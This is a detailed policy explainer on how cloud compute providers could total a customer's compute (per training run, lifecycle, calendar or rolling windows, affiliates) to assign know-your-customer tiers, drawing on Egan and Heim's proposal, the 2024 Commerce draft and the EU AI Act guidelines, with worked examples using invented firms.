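# How to count a cloud customer's compute for due diligence tiers: time windows, affiliates and joint use

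## Why the counting rule decides which cloud customers are checked

Companies that build and run artificial intelligence (AI) models often rent the computers they use. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips in large data centers, which most developers cannot afford to build. A compute provider, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, owns the hardware and sells access to it over the internet. Under the usual arrangement, called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer gets processors, storage and network connections, installs its own software on them and pays by the hour. The provider can end access at any time.

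Cloud providers already know a good deal about their customers' compute use, because they bill for it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that billing records and basic technical data probably let a provider estimate how much compute a job used and tell whether it was large-scale training. To find out what data a model was trained on, a provider would need the customer's code and files, which it does not normally look at.

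Know-your-customer (KYC) duties come from banking, where a bank must establish who its clients are and who owns them, and watch for suspicious activity. For a compute provider, KYC means finding out who is renting, who owns the renter and what the renter wants the chips for. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) noted that US cloud providers then did not have to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced AI chips. A foreign company that could not legally buy such chips could still rent time on them.

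Checking every customer closely would be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. Proposals for compute therefore tend to sort customers into due diligence tiers by compute volume, with the same depth of checks for every customer in a tier. Volume is a useful measure because models trained with more compute are typically more capable, and because the customers who use the most compute are few and rich. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so a developer working at that scale can probably afford some compliance work. Providers also already record compute volume, so they don't need to read customers' data to get it.

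The amount of compute a customer uses is still only a proxy for danger. Egan and Heim concede that some specialized models that need little compute already raise concerns about biochemical weapons, and they leave these models to other safeguards. Training methods improve, so a fixed threshold lets through more capable models each year unless it is lowered. Society may also get better at handling the risks, which would be a reason to raise the threshold.

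### From billed hours to FLOP

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. A total of FLOP measures how much computing someone did, and FLOP per second measures speed. The two are connected by a short formula:

compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed of one chip (FLOP per second) × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that chips deliver in practice. Suppose a chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100 when it works with 16-bit numbers, and runs at 40 percent utilization. One chip-hour, the unit on the customer's bill, is then 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, and 5 million chip-hours come to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

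The bill shows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, and the manufacturer publishes their peak speed, but utilization is uncertain. If the regulator tells providers to assume 100 percent, a bill for 5 million chip-hours comes to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times the total at 40 percent. The total then measures what the customer could have computed. Egan and Heim treat chip-hours as convertible to FLOP without fixing a utilization rate. They also note that developers run many experiments on the way to a finished model, so total use can be two to four times the compute of the training itself. On that estimate, a customer billed for 5 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilization might have trained a model that took only 1.8 to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

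US export controls instead use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The chip in the example does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 16,000. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. Published conversions give similar figures. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing the technology site TechCrunch, puts 12 million TPP at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or about 16,000 each. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 each.

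TPP does not account for how long a customer uses its chips. A customer that rents 750 of these chips for a day and one that rents them for a year both hold 12 million TPP, but at 40 percent utilization the one-day rental yields about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP and the one-year rental about 9.5 × 10^24. A TPP limit caps what a customer may hold at one moment, while a FLOP limit applies to what the customer has used, so a regulator that sets one must decide when counting starts and stops.

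### Three choices behind every total

The aggregation window is the span over which a customer's compute is counted. It can be a single training run, a calendar year, or a rolling period such as the past twelve months. The regulator must also decide whether to count only training or also inference (using a finished model to answer requests) and work unrelated to AI, since customers rent the same chips for all three.

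A counting rule also has to define whose use goes into the total. A company may have affiliates, companies that it owns or that share its owner, and each may hold its own account. Attribution means counting one company's compute toward the total of another company or of the group. The rule can base attribution on an ownership percentage, as US sanctions law does with its 50 percent rule, which extends restrictions to companies at least half owned by a sanctioned party.

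Alder and Birch are two invented companies with the same parent. In one year, Alder buys 25 million chip-hours, using 5 million for each of two training runs and 15 million for inference. Birch buys 50 million for its own work. The regulator sets thresholds at 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which create four tiers, and the provider counts each chip-hour as 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP.

| What the provider adds up | Total in FLOP | Alder's tier |
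|---|---|---|
| Alder's largest single training run | 7.2 × 10^24 | 1 |
| All of Alder's training in the year | 1.44 × 10^25 | 2 |
| All of Alder's work in the year | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3 |
| All work of Alder and Birch in the year | 1.08 × 10^26 | 4 |

Alder does the same things in every row, but it gets the lightest check under the first count and the deepest under the last. The figures are chosen so that each counting choice moves Alder by one tier. A customer with a single run of 10^27 FLOP lands in tier 4 however the provider counts, and a small web shop stays in tier 1. The counting rule matters for customers between these extremes, and for any customer willing to rearrange its affairs to join them.

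US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and Egan and Heim recount how customers responded by splitting their transactions across days and accounts, a practice called structuring. Splitting across days exploits the time window, and splitting across accounts exploits any weakness in how the bank combines customers. A compute customer can try the same two methods by dividing its work into smaller runs or using a second company.

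### The threshold scheme of Egan and Heim

Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the most developed early proposal for tying KYC to compute volume. They want the US government to set a threshold in total FLOP and require close checks of any customer that reaches it. They give no number, but suggest the threshold could start at the compute used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, and that government and industry would then review it regularly. They would accept light identity checks for customers below the threshold, so the scheme has two tiers.

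A customer above the threshold would give the provider its incorporation papers, the names of its directors, board members and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), and a general description of what it wants the compute for. The provider would verify the identities against government registries, keep records, and watch for use that does not fit the stated purpose. It would report to the government any customer that matched an official "high-risk" profile, which might include an unclear source of capital or a request for far more compute than the most advanced models of the day need.

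It is hard to time the check because a customer's total only becomes known as it accumulates. Egan and Heim argue that large orders rarely come as a surprise, because chips are scarce, customers need thousands of them in one connected cluster, and an order worth tens of millions of dollars goes through a sales team. When nobody knows the final figure in advance, they want the provider to monitor chip-hours continuously, with warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. KYC has to start when the customer reaches the threshold, and a customer that has not completed it loses access.

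The larger the cluster, the less notice the warnings give. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and the conversion used above, the limit is about 69 million chip-hours. A customer running 10,000 chips around the clock triggers the first warning after about 145 days, triggers the second after about 231, and reaches the limit after about 289. With 50,000 chips, this happens after about 29, 46 and 58 days. Twelve days between the second warning and the limit is not long to trace the owners of a company with a complex structure, so most of the checking probably has to start at the 50 percent warning.

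Egan and Heim predict that most customers will either stay far below the threshold or exceed it from the outset, because frontier training uses orders of magnitude more compute than ordinary AI work. That is plausible if the provider counts one training run at a time. It seems less plausible if the provider counts annual totals that include inference, because a company with a popular product and no frontier model could fall near the threshold.

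Egan and Heim's proposal leaves the three counting choices mostly open. It sets no time window for adding up a customer's compute. It applies the threshold to projects in one place and to customers in another, which gives different totals when a customer has more than one project. Egan and Heim exclude inference, although a bill in chip-hours does not separate it from training, and they hope that the type of cluster and the way its chips connect will help providers tell the two apart. They make each provider responsible for spotting one entity that poses as several customers, but they propose no ownership percentage at which two companies' totals should be combined.

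### The Commerce proposal of January 2024

The US government came closest to a general KYC rule for cloud providers on 29 January 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It set out draft regulations under two executive orders, one of January 2021 on foreign hackers' use of US cloud services and one of October 2023 on AI.

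The draft combined a general identity check with a narrower reporting duty. Every US provider of IaaS would have needed a written program to identify its customers and verify the foreign ones. A customer is "any individual or entity who contracts with an IaaS provider" to create or maintain an account. The provider would have collected each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and kept the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. BIS estimated that this would take 20 minutes per customer on average. The identity check would have applied regardless of how much compute a customer used, even to free trial accounts.

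Providers would also have had to identify each customer's beneficial owners, whom BIS defined as individuals who exercise substantial control over the customer or who own or control at least 25 percent of it. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the account fell outside the rules. This test determines whether any of the people behind an account are foreign, but it does not add accounts together. Two subsidiaries of one parent that sign separate contracts would be two customers with separate files, even if the same person owned both.

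Compute volume mattered under the other duty, which would have required a provider to report to Commerce within 15 calendar days when a foreign person's transaction resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious hacking. Knowledge of such a transaction would have been enough to trigger the duty, and BIS defined knowledge to include awareness of a high probability. Foreign resellers, companies abroad that rent US cloud capacity and sell it on, would have reported through their US supplier. The report would have named the customer and its ultimate beneficial owner, and given the run's start and end dates, the chip type and an estimate of the operations used. The provider would therefore have had to convert usage into FLOP itself.

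BIS did not define in the draft how large a model had to be to count as "large". It left the technical conditions to later interpretive rules and mentioned that they might include a threshold for the compute used to pre-train a model. It was clear enough, though, that compute would be counted per training run, with no annual total and no summing across affiliates. In one of the draft's examples, a US company starts training a model for a foreign client below the technical conditions, then makes adjustments that give it reason to think the model will meet them. The transaction becomes reportable at that point. The definition of "transaction" also covered arrangements designed to evade the rule, which might have caught a run that was split on purpose.

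Two think tanks had mixed views of the draft. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF shared the aim of keeping foreign hackers off US clouds but judged the proposed measures ineffective. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported customer identification despite its limits, but asked BIS to delay the AI training reports until allied countries adopted matching rules.

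The proposal appears to be still pending as of December 2026. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, described it in May 2026 as proposed and not enacted, though the entry's summary rests on a text collected in March 2025. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a page on a site that matches proposed federal rules with their final versions, showed no final version in February 2026. Neither is an official statement of status. In January 2025, President Trump revoked part of the draft's basis, the October 2023 order from which the training reports came.

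### What is law in December 2026

One volume threshold for rented compute is in force in the United States, under export controls. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers of covered chips have needed a license if they know that a data center will give companies based in China, or in certain other restricted countries, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers must also ask whether a foreign data center's customers belong to that group. The threshold determines when a license is needed, not which customers get deeper checks, and a data center has to know who owns a customer before it can tell whether the threshold applies.

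A separate KYC duty applies no matter how much compute a customer uses. Under a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, recipients of certain chips exported to China must run rigorous KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 allowed suppliers to ship up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year to any one recipient under a license exception, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). BIS declined to enforce the rule and then rescinded it in November 2026, so this limit no longer applies.

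No US rule in force appears to sort a cloud provider's ordinary customers into due diligence tiers by compute volume. Egan and Heim's scheme is a proposal in a policy paper, and the training reports in the Commerce draft have neither legal force nor a FLOP figure. Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that BIS had lobbied for that bill, apparently because it doubted its power to regulate compute rental at all, and that BIS had earlier advised that providing computational capacity was a service outside the export rules.

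## Counting compute by training run

The Commerce draft of January 2024 would have counted the compute of each training run separately and compared it with the threshold. In a training run, a developer repeatedly feeds data through a model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A run of 7 × 10^24 FLOP would count the same whether it took three weeks or six months.

Most finished models come out of several jobs, though. Developers usually begin with pre-training, a very large run on general material such as text from the internet, which gives the model its broad abilities. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks many times, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. Developers also have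 models write synthetic data, artificial examples for later training. A lifecycle total adds up the work on one model across all these stages:

lifecycle compute = pre-training + fine-tuning + RL + synthetic data generation + compute behind any reused model

Developers also use compute for failed runs, small experiments and tests of the finished model, and a counting rule has to include or exclude each of these. The European Union has published detailed guidance on which to count.

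### What the EU counts

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and put them on the market. The Act calls such a company a "provider", which does not mean a compute provider. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The model is then classed as having "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer can contest the presumption, but its duties continue while the European Commission considers the arguments.

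At the 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour used earlier, the threshold comes to about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 10,000 chips.

The Act refers to "cumulative" compute without listing everything that belongs in the total. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, particularly compute used directly to update the parameters. Pre-training and fine-tuning clearly count.

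The compute used to generate synthetic data counts if the data is not publicly accessible, even for examples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because a developer may be unable to tell that data from other public data. When a developer merges the parameters of several models, or starts training from an existing model's parameters, the compute used to create those earlier models also counts.

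The European Commission does not count compute that only teaches the developer's staff something, such as exploratory research that leads to better training methods, or discarded synthetic data from failed attempts. It also excludes evaluations, red-teaming (in which testers try to make the model misbehave), and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward model that grades attempts in RL. A developer may also omit calculations that its chips repeat to save memory.

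RL counts under the general rule because it updates the parameters, although it is not named among the stages that count. The compute used to generate the model's attempts during RL probably counts too, even for attempts the developer never uses, because they resemble private synthetic data. The treatment of failed runs also has to be inferred. If a developer abandons a pre-training run and nobody reuses the resulting parameters, its compute doesn't count by the Commission's reasoning, because the run contributed only lessons. If the run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, the compute used up to that copy counts because it contributed to the final model.

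The threshold for classing a model as general-purpose is much lower. The indicative criterion is more than 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary from July, treats that figure as current. For this lower test, the Commission counts only the compute that goes directly into updating the parameters. Compute used to generate private synthetic data therefore counts toward 10^25 but not toward 10^23. Hardly any developer will need to keep both counts, because the thresholds are a factor of 100 apart.

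### How developers estimate the total

Developers may use any method that, in their best judgment, is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. The European Commission describes two such methods. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, utilization and time, as in the formula given earlier. For one unnamed language model, the Commission takes 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second and 50 percent utilization, and gets about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

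The other method starts from the design of the model. For large language models of the common transformer type, with some exceptions, the Commission gives this approximation:

compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) took about 6 × 1.7 × 10^9 × 36 × 10^12 = 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. A compute provider has neither the parameter count nor the token count.

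The 30 percent margin matters close to a threshold. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.17 × 10^25, and the true figure could exceed the 10^25 threshold whenever the estimate is above about 7.7 × 10^24. The margin is generous, but developers first have to estimate before training has finished, when a tighter margin would be hard to meet. They should estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run begins, because by then they have reserved the chips and have a plan. If the estimate passes the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it does not, they must keep monitoring their actual and expected use, and notify the Commission when they learn that the total will pass the threshold.

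This procedure partly addresses Egan and Heim's worry about when to check a customer, because the developer knows roughly how much compute it plans to use and the rule requires it to record that figure.

The guidelines are the Commission's reading of the Act, which only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret with authority. They will still guide enforcement, according to the European Commission's web page introducing them, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models before release, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

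### The one-third test for modified models

Many companies take a model trained by someone else and train it further. Treating all of them as developers of new models would cover thousands of small adjustments. The European Commission therefore treats a company that modifies a model as the developer of the modified model only if the change is significant. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

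The test is relative because compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. Training on the same additional data takes ten times as much compute on a model ten times the size, so a fixed limit would catch light changes to large models and miss heavy changes to small ones.

Modifiers often do not know how much compute went into the original model. If they cannot estimate it either, their limit is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the original carries systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. This fallback is usually stricter than the real test. If the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a modifier that knows this may use up to a third of that, 2 × 10^25, before it becomes the developer. The limit for a modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the figure is a sixth as high. Modifiers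 therefore have a good reason to ask for the figure, and developers who keep it secret make it harder to build on their models.

Under the one-third test, a model can apparently exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold without anyone having to notify the Commission. If a company publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated firm adds 3 × 10^24, the addition is 37.5 percent of the original, so the firm becomes the developer of the modified model. It must also count the inherited compute, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 and triggers the presumption. If the firm adds only 2.5 × 10^24, the total is still 1.05 × 10^25, but the addition is 31 percent of the original, so the firm does not count as the developer on the indicative test. The original company never used more than 8 × 10^24, so it seems that neither would have to notify the Commission. This can happen whenever the original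 model's training compute is between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still designate such a model on its own initiative, and it describes the one-third figure as indicative.

The guidelines also do not explain how to treat a firm that modifies the same model several times, adding 20 percent each time. If each modification is counted separately, the firm never reaches the one-third threshold. Adding them up would be the sensible reading, since the test is meant to capture significant change, but a firm could argue otherwise.

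### A model below one threshold and above the other

Cedar, an invented company, builds a language model on rented chips. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and each chip-hour again yields 1.44 × 10^18.

| Activity | Million chip-hours | FLOP | In the EU total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.5 | 6.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | 1.0 | 1.4 × 10^24 | Yes |
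| Fine-tuning | 0.25 | 3.6 × 10^23 | Yes |
| RL, including the model's attempts | 2.0 | 2.9 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training the reward model | 0.25 | 3.6 × 10^23 | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | 0.5 | 7.2 × 10^23 | No |
| Abandoned runs and experiments | 7.0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Everything on the bill | 15.5 | 2.2 × 10^25 | |

Cedar's largest run is its pre-training, at 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so a per-run count leaves the company well below the threshold. The four activities that count toward the EU total add up to 7.75 million chip-hours, or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. If Cedar does the work in the order of the table, it crosses the threshold about 60 percent of the way through RL. Since it should have made its estimate before pre-training, it should have notified the Commission months earlier, unless it only decided on the additional RL later.

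Cedar's total compute is about 3.4 times its pre-training run, which is within Egan and Heim's range of two to four times. They give the range in a footnote without data, so it is better to treat it as an informed guess. Even if it is right, it doesn't help a provider much. Dividing Cedar's total by four and by two puts its largest run between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold lies between those figures, so the provider can't tell whether the run crossed it.

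Abandoned runs and experiments use the most compute, and both counts omit them. The omission makes sense in a law about the risks of a finished model, since an abandoned run adds nothing to what the model can do. But KYC is meant to tell a provider who is able to build a powerful model, and a customer that uses 7 million chip-hours on experiments has shown that it has the money and probably the staff. A lifecycle total that follows the EU's definition would miss such a customer until it trained something large.

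### What a compute provider can see of a run

Cedar could fill in this table from its own records. It chose the size of the model and the amount of data, scheduled each job, and knows which experiments it abandoned. Its cloud provider knows that an account used 15.5 million chip-hours on a certain type of chip.

The provider cannot easily find out more. Some providers sell "confidential computing" services that, as Egan and Heim point out, make it technically impossible to look at a customer's data. Heim and colleagues think that billing and technical data may be enough to recognize large-scale training, but they list protecting such methods against evasion as an unsolved problem. Even if a provider can recognize training, a per-run count requires it to know where one run ends and the next begins. A customer may reserve a cluster for half a year and use it for pre-training, experiments and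 tests in turn. If the chips go idle for two days and then start up again, the customer may have been repairing a fault in the same run or may be starting a new one.

The EU's distinctions are even harder for a cloud provider to apply, because billing data doesn't show whether synthetic data will become public, or whether a customer kept the results of an experiment or started from someone else's model.

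The European Commission counts every operation equally, however many bits the numbers have, so a training run's total also depends on the number format. Suppose a chip does 2,000 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers and 1,000 trillion with 16-bit ones. Its TPP is 16,000 in both cases, but an hour of 8-bit work adds twice as many FLOP to the EU total. The bill does not show which format the customer used.

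A provider can use chip-hours to rule out training runs. The chip in these examples performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per hour when it runs 16-bit operations at full speed without a pause, so a customer needs at least 2.8 million chip-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP. With 8-bit numbers at double speed, the minimum is about 1.4 million. A customer that has bought fewer than that from the provider cannot have carried out such a run there, but buying more does not show that a customer did. The method also fails for a lifecycle total that includes a reused model, because the earlier compute may have come from another company's data center years before.

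Above the minimum, the provider has to ask the customer. It could require customers to declare each large run in advance, with an estimate and a description of the method, and then compare the declaration with the bill. This would add little work for developers that sell in the EU, which already have to document their estimates. A dishonest customer would understate its runs. The provider would notice a declared total larger than the bill allows, but a low figure is harder to challenge. Cedar could truthfully attribute half of its chip-hours to abandoned work, and a dishonest customer could falsely claim the same. Egan and Heim mention "proof of training", a way for customers to show what they used compute for without revealing their code or data, but in 2023 they presented it as a potential concept.

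Customers can also split a run to stay below a per-run threshold. This can be as easy as saving a model's parameters halfway, ending the job and resuming it under another account. If the threshold is 10^25, two jobs of 6 × 10^24 would each fall below it. A lifecycle total would count the compute of both jobs, but to enforce it, the provider would have to know that they worked on the same model.

### Whether a single run still means much

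Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 with large pre-training runs in mind. As a developer moves more of its compute into later stages, less can be inferred about the model from its largest run. For example, two developers might each use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP over a model's lifecycle. If one puts 90 percent into pre-training, its largest run is 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which passes a threshold of 10^25. If the other splits its compute evenly between pre-training and RL, its largest run is only 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A per-run rule would put these two customers in different tiers for reasons unrelated to the risk of their models.

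RL is also harder for a cloud provider to recognize. Much of the compute goes into generating attempts, which is the same operation as answering users' requests, so part of a customer's training may look like inference. Separate groups of chips can generate attempts in parallel with little communication between them. This weakens one of the clues Egan and Heim hoped providers could use, the way the chips connect.

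In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission acknowledges that merging parameters and similar techniques make it difficult to say where one model ends and another starts. It therefore defines a model's lifecycle broadly, as beginning with the large pre-training run and including everything the same developer later does to the model, even after release. The Commission also notes that few modifications by other companies now pass the one-third test, but it expects the number to grow as companies use more compute for them.

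Under the broad definition, a total can keep rising for years. A developer that pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 1.2 × 10^24 of RL every quarter passes 10^25 in the third quarter without starting another large run. The rules are unclear on whether compute spent after release counts. The Act's explanatory text describes the total as covering work "prior to deployment", while the guidelines tell developers to monitor compute over the model's entire lifecycle. This difference could determine whether a model that is in regular use and retrained every few months crosses the threshold.

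Even this broad count misses an important kind of reuse called distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate another, usually larger one. The EU total includes the compute for generating private training examples with the larger model but not the compute for training the larger model itself. If the larger model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the examples 10^24 and the smaller model's own training 2 × 10^24, the smaller model counts at 3 × 10^24, although much of its ability may come from the larger one. Including the larger model's compute would close this gap, but it would also put tiny models above the threshold merely because they learned from a big one.

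So far, the pressure to change the EU threshold has come mostly from concern that models pass it too easily. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the 10^25 line within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which dates from 2023. The Commission had not committed to doing so, though it can change the number without a new act of parliament. The EU amended the AI Act in July, but the changes that Mayer Brown lists did not affect the compute thresholds.

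A regulator that copied the EU's approach for cloud customers would face this problem in a worse form. A lifecycle total is never smaller than its largest run, so switching from a per-run to a lifecycle count at the same threshold can only move customers up. The regulator would have to raise the threshold to keep the top tier equally small. The provider would also need to keep a file on every large model that each customer trains there, for as long as the customer keeps working on it, whereas cloud bills are organized by month and paying account, not by model.

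## Counting compute over rolling or calendar periods

A cloud provider can add up a customer's compute over a fixed period using only the dates and chip-hours on the customer's bills, even if it cannot tell where one training run ends and the next begins.

The proposal by Egan and Heim has no time limit, so a customer's total would never go down. If the provider counted from the day the account opened, a customer that kept 1,000 chips busy around the clock, at 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour, would reach 10^26 FLOP after about eight years without doing anything unusual.

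A calendar total counts from a fixed date, such as 1 January. The provider updates it every day and sets it back to zero when the next year starts:

today's calendar total = yesterday's calendar total + today's use

A rolling total covers a fixed number of days and always ends today, so the provider also subtracts the oldest day:

today's rolling total = yesterday's rolling total + today's use − use on the day that leaves the window

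Suppose the window is 365 days and a customer's total was 9 × 10^25 FLOP yesterday. If the customer uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP today and used 2 × 10^23 FLOP on the day that drops out of the window, the new total is 9.03 × 10^25 FLOP.

The provider has to keep a year of daily figures for each customer, which is no burden for a company that already bills by the hour. If it refunds chip-hours because a cluster was faulty, it must correct the figure for the day they were recorded as well as the total. Otherwise it will subtract the same chip-hours again when that day drops out of the window a year later.

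On any day, a customer's rolling twelve-month total is at least as high as their calendar-year total, because it includes everything since 1 January plus some of the previous year. If both tests use the same threshold, a customer who reaches it under the calendar-year test will therefore have reached it under the rolling test on the same day or earlier.

### Two customers near the threshold

Dogwood, an invented company, uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP from October to December and the same again from January to March, which takes about 19,000 chips. It uses nothing before or after. Its calendar-year total reaches 6 × 10^25 on 31 December, resets to zero, and reaches 6 × 10^25 again at the end of March, so it never crosses the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Its twelve-month rolling total passes the threshold around 1 March and reaches 1.2 × 10^26 by the end of that month. If the provider set warnings at 50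 and 80 percent of the threshold, the rolling total would trigger them in mid-December and at the end of January.

Elm, another invented customer, spreads one training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP evenly over 15 months. That is 8 × 10^24 FLOP a month, or about 7,600 chips running constantly. No twelve-month period contains more than 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just under the threshold, so Elm stays below it under both the rolling and calendar tests. A per-run test counts the whole run, so Elm crosses the threshold halfway through the thirteenth month.

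| Customer | Highest calendar-year total | Highest twelve-month rolling total | Largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogwood, two separate runs | 6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Elm, one long run | 9.6 × 10^25 at most | 9.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

If Dogwood used its six months of compute for a single run, the per-run test would also catch Dogwood, provided the provider knew it was one run.

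A customer can benefit from the calendar boundary by chance. If a project uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP evenly over 120 days, the calendar test misses it when New Year falls between its 20th and 100th day, because neither year then contains 10^26 FLOP. The chance of this is about 22 percent for a project that starts on a random date. A customer can also make sure of it by choosing the start date, and moving that date by a few weeks costs very little.

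A project shorter than a year that spans New Year is certain to reach a calendar-year threshold of 10^26 only if its total compute is at least twice that, because one of the two years must then contain at least 10^26. To be sure of catching every 10^26 project shorter than a year, a regulator would have to set the calendar-year threshold at 5 × 10^25, which would also cover ordinary customers that use half as much compute.

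Avoiding a rolling test takes longer. The customer has to slow down, as Elm did, or use just under 10^26, wait until that use leaves the window, and then continue. Either way, a developer gets its model months later. Some might accept that to avoid a check of their owners, but it is a much greater burden than moving a start date.

### How long the window should be

A window should be at least as long as the projects it is supposed to catch. If a run uses compute evenly and lasts longer than the window, its highest rolling total is:

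highest rolling total = compute of the run × length of the window ÷ length of the run

A run's length depends mostly on the number of chips. At the conversion used here, 10^26 FLOP takes about 145 days on 20,000 chips, 58 days on 50,000 and 29 days on 100,000. Developers of leading models use tens of thousands of chips, so runs at this threshold should fit comfortably into a year. A 30-day window would be too short, because on 50,000 chips it would capture only about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP of the run.

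These durations assume that the chips never stop, but real projects lose time to faults and pauses. Work on a model can also last much longer than its main training run, as a developer adds reinforcement learning. Both are reasons to choose a window longer than these durations.

Long windows are a problem because steady use adds up. The table shows how many chips, running continuously, would reach 10^26 FLOP within windows of different lengths.

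| Window | Chips in constant use |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 |
| 90 days | 32,000 |
| 12 months | 7,900 |
| 24 months | 4,000 |

Fir, a third invented company, uses 8,000 chips around the clock for weather forecasts and a translation service. It has never trained a large model, but it uses 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP over twelve months, which puts it in the top tier. Elm, whose monthly bill is about 5 percent smaller, is not in the top tier, even though it is training a model above the threshold.

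Lengthening the window to 24 months would catch Elm, but also every steady customer with about 4,000 chips. If the regulator also doubled the threshold, it would again miss Elm, along with any customer that trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in two months. Elm and Fir have nearly the same use over time, so no combination of one window and one threshold separates them. To tell them apart, the provider would have to know what the chips were doing.

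A regulator can catch customers like Dogwood earlier by adding a second limit to the twelve-month test, such as 5 × 10^25 in any 90 days, which corresponds to about 16,000 chips in constant use. Dogwood would cross that limit in mid-December instead of March. Fir, with 2.5 × 10^25 in 90 days, would stay well below it. The shorter window mainly catches customers that use compute quickly, and the shorter it is, the closer the test comes to measuring capacity.

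### How other regulators chose their windows

US banks total a customer's cash transactions over one business day to decide whether to report them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000. The bank adds up cash paid in and cash paid out separately, and counts all of its domestic branches together. Weekend deposits count as Monday's, so $6,000 on Saturday and $6,000 on Monday make a reportable $12,000.

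The same customer could deposit $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday without reaching the limit. The short window is meant to catch large amounts of cash that arrive at about the same time, and it keeps regular customers such as restaurants from reaching the limit merely by banking every day. To address deliberate splitting, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) prohibits structuring transactions to evade the report, so intent matters as well as the total.

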